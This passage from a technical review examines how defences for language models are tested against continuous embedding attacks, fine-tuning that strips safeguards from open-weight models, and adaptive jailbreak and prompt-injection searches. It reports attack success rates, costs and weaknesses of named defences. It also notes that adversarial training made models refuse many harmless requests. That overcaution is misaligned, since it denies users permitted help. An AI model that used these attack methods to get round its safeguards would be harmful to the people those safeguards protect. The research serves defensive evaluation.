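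Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their certificates address continuous perturbations, not word substitutions, and said that earlier work on verifying transformers used the same kind of ball. A small ball can still be useful for studying how a model works, but the findings may depend on its radius. The researchers examined two attention heads in GPT-2 that earlier research had assigned the same role. At a radius of 0.0005, they could certify one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one. At 0.002, they could certify neither.

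They also tried a set with a clearer connection to language, built from the embeddings of five paraphrases of a sentence. In BERT-tiny, the paraphrase set showed a difference between two attention heads that the ball of radius 0.002 did not. A set like this is better justified than a small ball because it contains other sentences that someone might write.

The BERT-tiny radii limit the change to each number in a vector, so they are not directly comparable with CAT's, which limit straight-line distance as a fraction of the average embedding length. BERT-tiny's vectors have 128 numbers each, so changing every number by 0.002 moves a vector a straight-line distance of 0.002 × √128, or about 0.023.

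As a rough guide, CAT's balls contain another token's embedding only if it points in nearly the same direction as the original. Two embeddings of average length separated by an angle φ are 2 sin(φ/2) average lengths apart, so they are within 0.1 of each other only if the angle is less than about 6 degrees, and within 0.3 only if it is less than about 17 degrees. At right angles, they are 1.4 apart.

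This weakens one argument for continuous attacks. Casper and colleagues described latent attacks as a relaxation of input attacks, meaning that they can produce every change a real input could, and more. That is true when the size of the changes is unlimited, but a small ball excludes most changes that a person could make by typing. Any protection against text attacks that comes from training within the ball has to extend beyond it, and only experiments can show whether it does.

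### Do models that resist continuous attacks also resist text?

Xhonneux and colleagues found that the protection often carried over. CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 70% to 5% on Gemma and from 87.5% to 17.5% on Mistral. The perturbations accounted for most of the reduction on Gemma, since training with the same loss but no attack lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, or one request in 40.

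After CAT, PAIR's success rate stayed at 40% on Phi-3 and fell only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral. CAPO protected Phi-3 better, and GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN failed on every request. But an attack that put 64 examples of compliance in the prompt still succeeded 17.5% of the time.

The paper also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the p-value of 0.0075 implies that the calculation used only four models (with four points, the p-value is one minus the correlation). All were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, and both attacks use gradients to make a chosen reply more likely. The result is therefore little evidence about other models or about attacks like PAIR.

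*MIXAT* tested CAT on more models. The figures are success rates in per cent on 40 requests:

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, CAT | GCG, MixAT | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85 | 5 | 12.5 | 97.5 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3-8B | 47.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 67.5 | 70 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 5 | 5 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 97.5 | 65 | 2.5 |

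CAT greatly reduced GCG's success on all four models, but it gave much less protection against PAIR, and none on Llama 3. A likely reason is that PAIR reframes the whole request, which moves it much further from the original than a small perturbation can. MixAT starts from a paraphrase, so its perturbations are centered on text that already resembles a PAIR attack. Training Zephyr on paraphrases without continuous perturbations still left GCG with a success rate of 55%.

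The PAIR figures are noisy. In three runs against the same CAT version of Zephyr, PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests, while GCG stayed between 5% and 7.5%. A single run could make the transfer look much better or worse than it is. On a larger set of 240 requests, PAIR succeeded on 21%.

Some of the robustness also comes from refusing harmless requests. On a set of 250 harmless requests that can sound dangerous, the original Llama 3 answered 98%, the CAT version 48% and the MixAT version 40%. Developers who choose the radius only by how many attacks fail may select a model that refuses many such requests.

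Perturbing both embeddings and activations during training has also shown good results. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B to refuse harmful requests, with and without these perturbations. Refusal training alone reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding the perturbations reduced it to 0.9%. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone but fell to 3.3% with the perturbations. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of perturbing activations from that of perturbing embeddings. The researchers could still jailbreak the model by hand with ordinary language.

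### Continuous attacks as a quick test

Researchers can also use a continuous attack to estimate how well a model would withstand slower attacks. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt et al., 2025) compared three quick tests with a combination of six text attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on 33 models and 300 harmful requests. The six attacks together produced 727 prompts per request, and the combination succeeded if any prompt worked.

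The full set of attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one GPU. The embedding attack took about 5 seconds, roughly 350 times faster. The other two tests took about a second each. One, called prefilling, starts the model's reply with an agreement to help, and the other sends the harmful request unchanged.

The radius for a quick test has to separate strong models from weak ones, but it doesn't have to represent a real attacker. If the radius is so large that the attack always succeeds, or so small that it always fails, every model gets the same score. The best radius is the one whose results most closely predict those of slower attacks.

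Sending the request unchanged was the best way to rank models from different families. Its rank correlation with the full set of attacks was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order.) But most models complied with fewer than 5% of unchanged requests, so this test predicted the actual success rate poorly. Embedding attacks predicted it better, and also ranked models better when the researchers used fewer than 50 requests.

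These results support using continuous attacks to compare models or to choose a promising checkpoint during training. They are less useful for deciding whether a particular model is safe, because correlations across 33 models can be high even when a few models don't fit the pattern. For example, a developer who tested the CAT-trained Llama 3 only with GCG or another gradient-based attack would have missed its weakness to PAIR. The correlations could also weaken if developers trained models directly against the continuous attacks used to test them. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues included some models trained with continuous attacks, but noted that their results still needed checking on other attacks and larger models.

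### When the attacker holds the weights

Users of an ordinary chat service can't submit altered embeddings, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can feed it any vectors they like. This makes continuous attacks a real threat to open-weight models, but nothing in the software limits the changes to a radius such as 0.1 or 0.002.

Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit to check that their attack was working properly, and it broke every model, including the ones they had trained to resist it. Those trained models were more robust to attacks within the limit, and many text attacks failed against them as well.

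The attacker still needs a useful answer, which may set a looser limit on the change. In one example from *MIXAT*, adding a continuous perturbation to a paraphrase that had already worked made the model repeat the word "the". An attack in this setting should therefore count as successful only if it produces a coherent harmful answer, not just a high probability for the first few words. A study of this attacker would do better to leave the distance unlimited and report the number of steps or the computation needed to get such an answer. It should also consider fine-tuning, since anyone who can alter a model's vectors can usually retrain its weights.

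## How much fine-tuning must an open-weight model withstand?

Developers train safeguards into a model before they release its weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to undo those safeguards with more training. Researchers who test whether the safeguards hold need a budget for this extra training, which they usually state as a number of steps. The largest budget in each published study ranges from 8 steps to 10,000.

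### What the attacker chooses

At each step of fine-tuning, the training program takes a batch of B examples, measures the model's loss on them and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. In its simplest form, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla \ell_i(\theta_t),$$

where θₜ stands for the weights after t steps, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, so

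$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{examples}\times\text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}.$$

With 9,000 examples, three epochs and a batch size of 8, for example, the run takes 3,375 steps.

The attacker chooses all of these settings after the release, along with the data and the learning rate schedule. They can train every weight or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones. The developer has to finish the safeguard before the release, and an attacker who finds it still working can keep training.

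*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker would not use a significant fraction of the computation needed to pretrain the model, because anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards. It gives 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit on fine-tuning, but the argument supports a much larger one. For example, the models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on 550 billion tokens. One per cent of that is 5.5 billion tokens, or about 170,000 steps with 16 examples of 2,048 tokens each.

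### Eleven studies and several units

An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* compares the paper's fine-tuning attacks with those in ten other studies. All of them tried to elicit dual-use biological knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters. One study is by Tamirisa and colleagues, and another, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), reassesses their work. The rest are by Deeb and Roger and by groups led by Fan, Hu, Sheshadri, Che, Łucki, Qian and Muhamed. The last column below is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size.

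| Study | Most steps | Largest batch | Most distinct examples | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 15 | 32 |
| Fan and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 20 | 60 |
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 398 | 32 | 1,273 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 54,258 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 50,000 | 64,000 |
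| Qian and colleagues | 1,470 | 4 | 735 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 628 | 6,280 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 10,000 | 16 | 80,000 | 160,000 |

The studies rank differently by training steps than by examples processed. Łucki and colleagues ran the second-largest number of steps, but with a batch size of 1 they processed only 3,000 examples, counting repeats. Tamirisa and colleagues ran a sixth as many steps but may have processed up to 64,000 examples. These totals are upper bounds because they multiply each study's longest run by its largest batch size, which may come from different experiments.

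The table lists how long researchers trained, which can overstate how long the safeguards lasted. Some runs, including those of Qi and colleagues, were much longer than necessary for the attack to succeed.

Attacks are also hard to compare by number of examples. Someone who trains repeatedly on two examples has far less data to collect than someone who needs 80,000, and examples range in length from a sentence to several pages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists tokens, steps, computation and effort as competing measures, and notes that the field has no standard procedure for these tests.

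### How defences build in a limited attacker

Many defences also include their own attack budget, because the developer has to represent future attackers during training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and found four basic forms of loss function. Each form starts from an ordinary alignment loss, which rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones well.

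The first form trains the model to stay aligned under any small change δ to its weights or activations:

$$\big(\text{highest alignment loss for any }\delta\text{ in }\Delta\big)+\lambda\times\big(\text{loss on general tasks}\big).$$

The second term keeps the model useful, and λ sets how much that term counts. The set Δ resembles an epsilon ball, except that it usually surrounds the model's weights or activations instead of an input. Two defences, Vaccine and VAA, train the model to withstand perturbations inside Δ, with Vaccine perturbing activations and VAA perturbing weights. However, fine-tuning can move the model outside Δ.

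A second approach is to remove the information an attacker would build on. RepNoise, for example, pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. It can scramble only the representations that exist before release, and later training may create new ones.

Other defences simulate the attack. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, producing weights θ′, and then adjusts the original so that the attacked copy behaves as the developer wants:

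$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\,R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta).$$

Here R penalises a bad outcome after the attack, such as compliance with harmful requests. The budget is the number of attack steps the defence simulates. Booster simulates one, while tampering attack resistance (TAR), by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates 64.

The last form is a trap in which improving the model on harmful examples damages it elsewhere, leaving the attacker with a model that is no longer useful. One version, SEAM, trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless examples point in opposite directions, but nothing maintains this relationship once the attacker starts changing the weights.

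TAR shows that the length of the simulation can matter. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximize the simulated attacker's prediction error, but the model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding the attacked model for being uncertain about its next word worked better, and eventually held the attacker back throughout all 64 steps of the simulation.

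Tamirisa and colleagues then tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, the protected model averaged 35.2% after the attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. The protection held well beyond 64 steps, but it lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, even before any attack. Some attacks that used LoRA-style training or unfamiliar learning rates worked better than the rest, which the researchers took as a sign that TAR depends on the attacks used in training.

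### What happened when the attack continued

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether these built-in limits matter in practice by keeping one simple attack running. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used LoRA to fine-tune each defended model on 9,000 pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. They did this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison.

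At 21 points in each run, an automated judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 other harmful requests from 0 to 1 for usefulness. Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520).

A rise of 0.022 is small, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative than the count of 72. After three epochs on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so the defences had made almost no difference.

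A useful attack also has to leave the model's general ability intact, which Zloczower and colleagues measured with 600 ordinary test questions. Fine-tuning sometimes improved that ability. At the highest learning rate, it raised the harmfulness score of the Llama 2 model protected by Vaccine from 0.013 to 0.393 and its general score from 0.451 to 0.537. The attack appears to have undone the protection along with some of the damage the defence had done to general ability.

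In other runs, the attack also reduced the model's general capability. On Zephyr with CTRAP, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while the general score fell from 0.574 to 0.501, which still leaves a fairly capable model. On Qwen3 with VAA, the attack broke the safeguard but left a model of little use. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, and the general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing would score on four-option questions.

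The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. However, this model's general score started at only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and fell to 0.378 at the highest learning rate. It may be hard to misuse partly because it is less capable. Zloczower and colleagues also pointed out that the attack ran for only three epochs, so a longer one might still succeed.

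In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same steps as in the undefended model. The later epochs were often unnecessary, which suggests that many of these defences were already weak at ordinary budgets. The intermediate results don't show the minimum budget an attacker needs, though, because the learning rate schedule was set for the full run. The rate climbed gradually over the first 337 steps, and an attacker who planned to stop at step 300 would have raised it sooner.

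The experiment used one dataset and one random seed per run, and it tested no RepNoise-style defence. The researchers also had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which was originally designed to remove biological knowledge. Even so, a defence that fails against a plain attack on public data is unlikely to do better against an attacker who tunes the settings.

### The same number of steps can give different results

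A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples, and changing the seed alone can determine whether a safeguard survives. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the RepNoise defence, reported this problem in an appendix. At a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, the defence lasted three epochs with seed 17, but the attack defeated it within one epoch with seed 7. The main results all used seed 42, a common default.

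Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise tests with the original code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. At two of the learning rates, the worst of five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. TAR could also fail with new random seeds under nearly the original conditions. They then varied the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the fine-tuning data and the prompt format used for scoring, and found that such small changes could make the defences much less effective.

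The claims for TAR also changed. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR was originally claimed to resist 28 attacks for up to 5,000 steps. The later version of Tamirisa and colleagues' paper describes resistance to "hundreds of steps" and 26 attacks, which matches the 500 steps in the *Deep Ignorance* table.

Seeds can also reverse a ranking. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with another defence, BECON, using three seeds. The figures are harmfulness scores after the attack, so lower is better:

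| Attack | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

RepNoise looks better on the first seed and worse on the other two. The averages for the second attack are nearly equal, but an attacker can run the training several times and keep the most harmful model. Judged by its worst scores, BECON is better in both cases, with 27.5 and 34.3 compared with 44.4 and 46.2 for RepNoise.

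Repeating a fine-tuning run, like repeating a query, gives an attacker more chances to succeed. If 40% of seeds break a safeguard, an attacker who tries five has a 92% chance of finding one that works. Researchers who set a budget of 1,000 steps should therefore state whether it covers one run or all the attacker's attempts, including those used to find good settings.

### When the model never learned the material

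Fine-tuning can remove refusals quickly because the model already has the withheld knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether attackers would need much more training if the model had never learned it. The paper trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats, so an attacker would have to teach them the subject.

*Deep Ignorance* attacked its filtered models by training them on relevant scientific text for two epochs, a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models showed substantial resistance throughout, for more than ten times as long as existing defences added after pretraining. The attack used three times as many steps as the one by Zloczower and colleagues but at least 22 times as many tokens, because theirs used at most 512 tokens per example, or about 14 million in total.

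This is the strongest result in the table, but it concerns factual knowledge. Filtering out toxic and harmful text made models with 1.7 billion parameters only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning when the attacker just wanted them to comply with harmful requests.

An attacker may also be able to supply the missing facts. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning may therefore overstate how well a model is protected if it can search the web.

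### What do thousands of steps cost?

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues observed that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A rough calculation supports the price. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on a batch of eight examples with 512 tokens each takes

$$6 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 8 \times 512 \approx 197\ \text{TFLOPs}$$

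per step. At 100 TFLOPs per second and $2 an hour, as in the earlier GCG estimate, the totals are:

| Steps | TFLOPs | Time on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9,800 | 1.6 minutes | $0.05 |
| 500 | 98,000 | 16 minutes | $0.55 |
| 5,000 | 983,000 | 2.7 hours | $5.46 |
| 10,000 | 1,966,000 | 5.5 hours | $10.92 |

A defence that lasted 5,000 steps instead of 500 would be a tenfold improvement by the usual measure, but overcoming it would cost this attacker only about $5 more. The full attack by Zloczower and colleagues would cost at most $3.69, less than the price of two full GCG searches at the same rates. Each GCG search produces a suffix for a single request, whereas a fine-tuned model can comply with any number of requests.

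Fine-tuning costs more with longer training examples. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. Cost also rises in proportion to the number of model parameters in use, and an attacker may need many runs to find settings that work. Twenty runs of 5,000 steps would still cost only about $109 on the smaller model.

Data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computation, although Casper, O'Brien and colleagues considered this uncertain. An attacker who only wants to remove refusals can use public collections of harmful requests and answers, as Zloczower and colleagues did. Finding and preparing specialist material takes more knowledge, and a count of fine-tuning steps does not measure that work.

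A fine-tuning budget also leaves out tampering that involves no fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that weight edits requiring no training could defeat safeguards built to resist fine-tuning, including TAR and SEAM. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argued that resisting fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves can often manipulate it with less effort.

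### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer can instead assume that the safeguards will fail and ask how dangerous the model could become, as OpenAI did before it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explained that a rigorous assessment should cover a "reasonable range of ways" a malicious party could feasibly modify a model.

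*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do substantial further training. One million dollars would pay for about 10,000 attacks at the $100 estimated for *Deep Ignorance*, though the models and training methods were very different.

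Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while maintaining general ability. They then used it to train the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to perform as well as possible in biology, with specialist questions and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with hacking exercises in a coding environment.

The resulting models generally scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, found that the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities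 available in open models, and the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI did not give the other open models the same fine-tuning as gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison may therefore overstate how much of an advance gpt-oss was over them. The results also applied to models current in mid-2025, and attackers with newer data or training methods could do better.

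The budget is in some ways more realistic than a step limit, because it covers skill, data and infrastructure as well as computation, but it is harder to check. As *Deep Ignorance* noted, the paper doesn't report the number of steps, the batch size or the number of examples. One chart shows scores rising during training, but its horizontal axis is labelled only as "linear in the number of steps". Outside researchers therefore can't tell whether the model had reached its limit or whether a longer run would have raised scores further. The seven-figure sum also describes the assumed attacker and doesn't show how much computation was used.

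Wallace and colleagues withheld some detail to avoid helping attackers. Publishing the total number of steps and the amount of computation used would probably reveal much less than publishing the data or the training recipe, and it would make the result easier to compare with later tests.

### What a step count can still be used for

Researchers can use fine-tuning steps to compare defences under identical conditions, even if no number of steps can guarantee safety. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) proposed measuring a model's safety throughout a 500-step attack. They argued that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally unsafe.

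Their measure multiplies safety by general capability at each point and adds up the results:

$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\times\text{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral, and T is the length of the attack. The published scores are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the run. Suppose two models keep capability at 0.6, but their safety drops from 0.7 to 0.3 when the safeguard fails, at step 400 in one model and step 50 in the other. Over 500 steps, their average scores are 0.37 and 0.20. Over 10,000 steps, they are 0.19 and 0.18. The choice of budget therefore determines whether the difference looks large or negligible.

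Multiplying by capability lowers the scores of defences that work by damaging the model. The version of Llama 3 with TAR had an average safety score of 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144, below what guessing would achieve on four-option questions. It came last of the eleven models, with a TRI of 0.145. A version trained with latent perturbations scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316, but that gap is too small to mean much because Dahlgren and Muhamed used 100 questions per benchmark. They also checked the models only every 100 steps, so they couldn't distinguish a failure at step 10 from one at step 90.

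Step counts are also useful for studying people who don't intend to remove a safeguard. A company might fine-tune a model on its own documents and weaken its refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues distinguish this average-case safety problem from the security problem of a determined attacker. Ordinary users have a typical training budget, which researchers could measure, and they won't keep training until the safeguard breaks. *Deep Ignorance* reports that when its models were fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking, a widely used defence, quickly lost its effect, while data filtering remained effective.

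For deliberate attacks, Qi and colleagues recommended narrower claims, which they compared to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model could similarly specify the data, training methods, learning rates, number of attempts and total steps that the tests covered. The comparison is limited because 15 minutes can be enough if an alarm brings the police, but nobody interrupts an attacker who is training a downloaded model at home. Readers can learn from a bounded claim about an open-weight model how much effort an attack takes, but not whether that effort would deter anyone.

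### When the provider runs the training

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through a hosted service. The customer supplies the examples, but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. A limit of 500 steps can then constrain an attacker, because the provider can enforce it. The provider can also cap the learning rate, inspect the data, test the finished model and monitor how customers use it.

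Some defences only work fully when the model's provider runs the fine-tuning. Antibody, one of the fifteen defences in the survey by Zloczower and colleagues, changes how much each customer example counts during fine-tuning. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model without this reweighting.

A step limit alone would probably protect very little. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone even the best safety training and unlearning methods within dozens of steps, and many legitimate customers need more steps than that. If customers can resume training a model they have already fine-tuned, the provider also has to count steps across all their runs. Screening the training data helps, but attackers may disguise harmful examples as harmless ones.

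A provider may even relax these controls for a while. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a developer could offer hosted fine-tuning as a trial before releasing a model's weights. The developer would then usually want to leave the training data unrestricted, to see how people would misuse the model once it was open.

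## Should a defence be tested against a limited attacker at all?

An attacker who has downloaded a model can keep training it beyond the budget researchers used in their test, and one who writes prompts can often keep trying too. Many security researchers therefore want defences tested against an attacker with no limit on effort. Others reply that almost every defence fails such a test, and that measuring how much effort an attack takes is more useful.

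### An attacker who knows the design

The case for the unlimited attacker comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, applied this principle to machine learning and advised researchers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works.

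"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" allows the defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each query qualify, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

The attacker also has to use this knowledge well, which is harder to guarantee in a test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried their own adaptive attacks.

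*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". A defence-adaptive attacker knows the defence's design, while an iterative-adaptive attacker changes each attempt in response to earlier results. Someone who studies a defence and writes one prompt against it is only defence-adaptive, and an automated search that uses no information about the defence is only iterative-adaptive.

### Searching until success stops rising

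Carlini and colleagues also wanted researchers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends as long as it takes to find the best attack. Random testing is a poor substitute because it misses rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who deliberately searches for one may find it.

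They advised plotting success against the number of iterations and continuing until the curve is flat, when doubling the iterations should make no difference. They remarked that few reasonable threat models describe an attacker who can run 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000. For image attacks at an epsilon of 8/255, they wrote that white-box searches generally levelled off within 100 to 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks could need more than 100,000 queries. Zloczower and colleagues followed the same advice when they kept fine-tuning defended models, and the safeguards failed.

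Carlini and colleagues objected to limits on the attacker's search, but they accepted limits on the input, because an attacker who may change anything can swap the picture for another. They also said that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the limits the defence claims to cover.

The rule that a defence should be tested without limiting the attacker's effort is harder to apply to language models. Jailbreaks and prompt injections usually have no input constraint, so without an effort limit the test has no natural stopping point. The success rate of Best-of-N attacks, for example, can still be rising after thousands of samples.

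### Twelve defences and a contest

The main evidence that limited tests mislead comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences add reminders to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, use a separate model as a detector, or rely on a hidden check.

The researchers used four kinds of search and chose the ones they expected to work best against each defence. One follows gradients, another trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, a third has a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts, and the fourth relies on people. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose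 from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with these searches.

The defence MELON shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing a defence's design. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with the paper and the code.

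The human attackers defeated all 40 challenges in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% within its cap of 800 queries. The comparison favours people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. But the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a plateau can mean that one method is stuck, even when other attacks would work.

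Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computation. They said that their aim was to learn whether each defence works, and not how hard it is to break. They also warned against comparing defences, partly because the benchmarks differed. However, seven of the defences faced the same automated search on the same benchmark, and the results contain some information about effort. These are the figures for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

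| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries when search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
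| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

None of these defences is robust, but some are weaker than others. Spotlighting made almost no difference to the attacker, while PIGuard more than tripled the median number of queries and prevented 29% of the attacks within the cap. The medians leave out failed attacks, so they understate the effort needed against PIGuard. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

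The contest results also show how the defence changed the effort an attack took. On one MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, the share of submissions that succeeded fell from 11.1% without the defence (about 9 submissions per success) to 0.4% with it (about 250). On OpenAI's GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4%. These rates are rough because participants varied in skill and kept submitting after they had succeeded, to find shorter attacks.

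### The case for measuring cost

Many security measures work by making attacks too expensive. *Broken Gates* (2026), a study of defences against web bots, describes a Captcha as secure only while automated access costs more than it is worth. A program that solves the puzzle slowly and at high cost has technically broken the Captcha, but the website may still be well protected against spam.

If no model can withstand an unlimited attacker, testing against one will give every model the same result. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A Google DeepMind study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., November 2026), supports this view. In the study, 16 cooperating AI agents attacked seven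 models on 100 scenarios, with 20 target calls per agent and 320 in total. The agents all ran on Gemini 4 Argon and tried to make the target take a harmless action that its user hadn't requested.

| Target model | ASR@150 | ASR@320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
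| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

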